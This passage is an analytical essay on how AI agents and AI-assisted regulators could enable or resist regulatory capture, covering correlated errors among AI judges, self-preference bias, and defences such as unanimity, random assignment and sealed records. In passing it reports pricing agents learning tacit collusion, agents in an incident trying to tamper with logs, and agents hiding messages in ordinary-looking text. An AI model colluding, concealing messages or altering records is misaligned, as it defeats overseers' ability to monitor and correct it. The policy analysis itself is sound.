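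Coordination between machines would matter more if regulators also handed their work to AI agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation by Calvano and others in which competing pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If AI agents did the accountant's and the engineer's jobs for the town, they might likewise learn by trial and error to keep silent together, without consulting each other. This is speculative, since a price war and a town's inspections have little in common. The paper also reports a simulation by Chica and others in which a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average removed nearly all the collusion, so the designers of such agents would have some remedies.

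### Overseers that rely on similar AI models

Regulators with more documents than their staff can read may use AI models to read them. If their models make the same mistakes, a misleading document that gets past one regulator will often get past the others, without the firm having to bribe or persuade anybody.

Researchers measure this problem by asking how many independent judges a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

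effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the number above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

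More capable models are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, chose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time on the main set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If two regulators used models that each wrongly cleared 8% of bad filings, 4.8% of bad filings would get past both with that correlation, compared with 0.6% if the errors were independent.

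AI models' mistakes may continue to grow more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Hossain and colleagues tried to reproduce the strong correlation by training small models on people's preferences, a common way to make models more useful, but the correlation fell slightly. The cause of the strong correlation remains unknown.

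Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. In one comparison, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. A regulator's model might therefore judge documents written by a related model more leniently, without anyone at the firm intending it. METR has already run a similar risk by using a model from the same family as the one it was investigating.

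None of these experiments involved a regulator or a firm trying to mislead one. The questions were short, with answers the researchers could mark, while a safety report runs to many pages and may mislead by what it leaves out. Human staff would also read at least some of what the models had cleared. The experiments suggest that shared mistakes are likely, but they cannot show how often such mistakes would change a regulator's decision.

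### Why approaching several overseers is risky

Each official a firm approaches may report it. If the risk of exposure is 5% for each overseer and the risks are independent, the firm faces a 14% chance of exposure with three overseers (1 − 0.95³) and 23% with five. Approaching three overseers every year for five years, at the same risk each time, would raise the chance to 54%.

Adding overseers can deter a firm even if each one is as easy to win over as before. Suppose the scheme is worth $1 million, exposure costs $5 million, and each overseer the firm approaches adds an independent 5% chance of exposure. The expected cost of exposure is $250,000 with one overseer and about $713,000 with three, so the scheme is still profitable. With five, the expected cost is about $1.13 million, which is more than the scheme is worth.

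The 14% figure also depends on the overseers being different from each other. If all three share an outlook or use the same tools, whatever keeps one from noticing the approach or objecting to it will often stop the others too, and the risk of exposure falls back towards 5%. Similar overseers are also easier to mislead together.

An AI system usually leaves a fuller record than a lobbyist who makes his case over lunch. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand what the agents in the July incident had done and why. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had let them in, which a company with something to hide would not do willingly. Greenblatt adds that the agents had tried to tamper with logs, and Idowu and colleagues cite research in which AI agents hid messages inside ordinary-looking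 text. Records are therefore a strong safeguard only if regulators have the power to demand them and the firm cannot alter them first.

Payments would also leave traces, because an AI-run organization would still need bank accounts, and AI does not obviously make it easier to disguise a bribe as a consulting fee. Somebody would own the organization, and a court could fine it or bar it from public contracts. Idowu and colleagues point out that it is hard to trace a decision to a particular AI agent, and that a developer can replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered copy. These are serious problems for any rule that punishes agents, but a rule that punishes the company avoids them.

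An organization with few employees has few people who might inform on it, as former staff did at Wells Fargo. An AI-run organization would have nobody inside who might fear prison, have second thoughts or call a hotline, unless the law required it to keep people in roles where they could report wrongdoing.

Regulators can also use AI and compare notes. If the company told the accountant one thing and the engineer another, a search of both agencies' correspondence might reveal it in minutes. Idowu and colleagues review machine-learning tools that help authorities spot rigged bids for public contracts, including tools that still work when only some of the bidders are colluding. Those tools learn from past cartel cases, however, and there are no past cases of AI-run capture.

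Authorities that pursue cartels also offer leniency to the first member to confess. The truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel whose other members had to pay. A government could make regulators the same offer. Like the town's $80 for a lone report, it would give each regulator who knew of the others' guilt a reason to break the side deal and confess before a colleague did.

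### How well the defences would hold up

Requiring every overseer's consent is the simplest defence. It prevents the cheap bribery that works on majorities, because the firm needs every vote and so must pay every member in full, even if it uses a go-between. The rule gives less protection against shared mistakes. With the error rates above, requiring a second approval from a similar AI model only cuts the share of bad filings that get through from 8% to 4.8%. Requiring unanimity also makes it easier for the firm to block a ban.

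Using different tools helps reduce shared mistakes, but switching to another leading company's model helps little. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between leading models from the same company. The correlation between leading models and smaller, freely available ones was only 0.07. Adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

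The mixed panel was sometimes less accurate than the best three leading models alone. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 93.3% for those models, and 71.3% of the time on another, compared with 68.0%. Keeping human readers may increase independence more. Kohli's corresponding figure was 4.0 to 5.8 judges for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panel.

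Whether regulators should see different evidence is a harder choice. Regulators who look at different evidence are less likely to miss the same problem, but in the town's case they cost the least to keep honest when they saw the same evidence. Two inspectors could analyze the same data with different methods, which would probably keep part of both benefits.

Overseers could also limit how much they have to read. The AI systems' advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human speed and length. An agency might therefore cap the length of a firm's arguments and decline open-ended conversations with its AI systems. The cap should not cover data, or a firm could use it as an excuse to leave out bad results.

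Random assignment makes capture harder because the firm cannot choose lenient overseers and has to approach many more people to be confident of winning over the right ones. Suppose a state draws three overseers at random from a pool of 20, all three must consent, and the firm has to make its approaches before the draw. Suppose also that each approach has a 5% risk of exposure and otherwise succeeds.

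| Overseers approached | Chance that all three drawn are among them | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 23% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 40% |
| 15 | 40% | 54% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% |

An AI-run organization could easily approach all 20 potential overseers, but that ease does not reduce the risk that one of them will disclose the approach. Drawing three overseers from the 20 gives less protection if the organization can wait until after the draw, because it then has only three people to approach. The draw would therefore work best if the overseers served briefly and the state kept their names secret until they began.

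Rotation prevents the long relationships that side deals depend on. With the town's figures, an accountant who expects to move on after three years would gain too little from future bribes to stay silent about proof she could report alone. Idowu and colleagues note that agencies also rotate staff to stop them from adopting the industry's outlook. But a new accountant arrives knowing nothing, while the company's AI system retains every conversation with her predecessor, so she may have to learn the history from the company itself.

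Shared records would help with that, and would let regulators check whether the firm had given them all the same account. But of the defences, they fit least well with separation, because a complete common file would let the accountant and the engineer coordinate, which could cost the town its $14.40. Idowu and colleagues describe the same conflict in markets, where openness helps to fight corruption but also lets cartel members check that nobody is cheating. Auctioneers often respond with sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the agreed price without the others noticing in time.

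Regulators could borrow that idea by sharing some records immediately and others later. Each would log every contact with the company in a common archive right away but file its findings sealed, and the archive would release the findings only once both regulators had filed. The accountant could then see that the company had told the engineer a different story, but not what he had concluded. If the company claimed that he was keeping quiet, she could not check the claim before filing her own report.

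Sealing the findings also has drawbacks. If the engineer finds a cracked dam, he has to be able to warn everyone that day, so the rule would need an emergency exception, which a firm could try to exploit. Separated regulators may also leave inspections to each other, although a shared timetable would solve that without revealing any findings. The archive would need a keeper independent of both agencies and the firm, because anyone who could open the findings early could act as the go-between.
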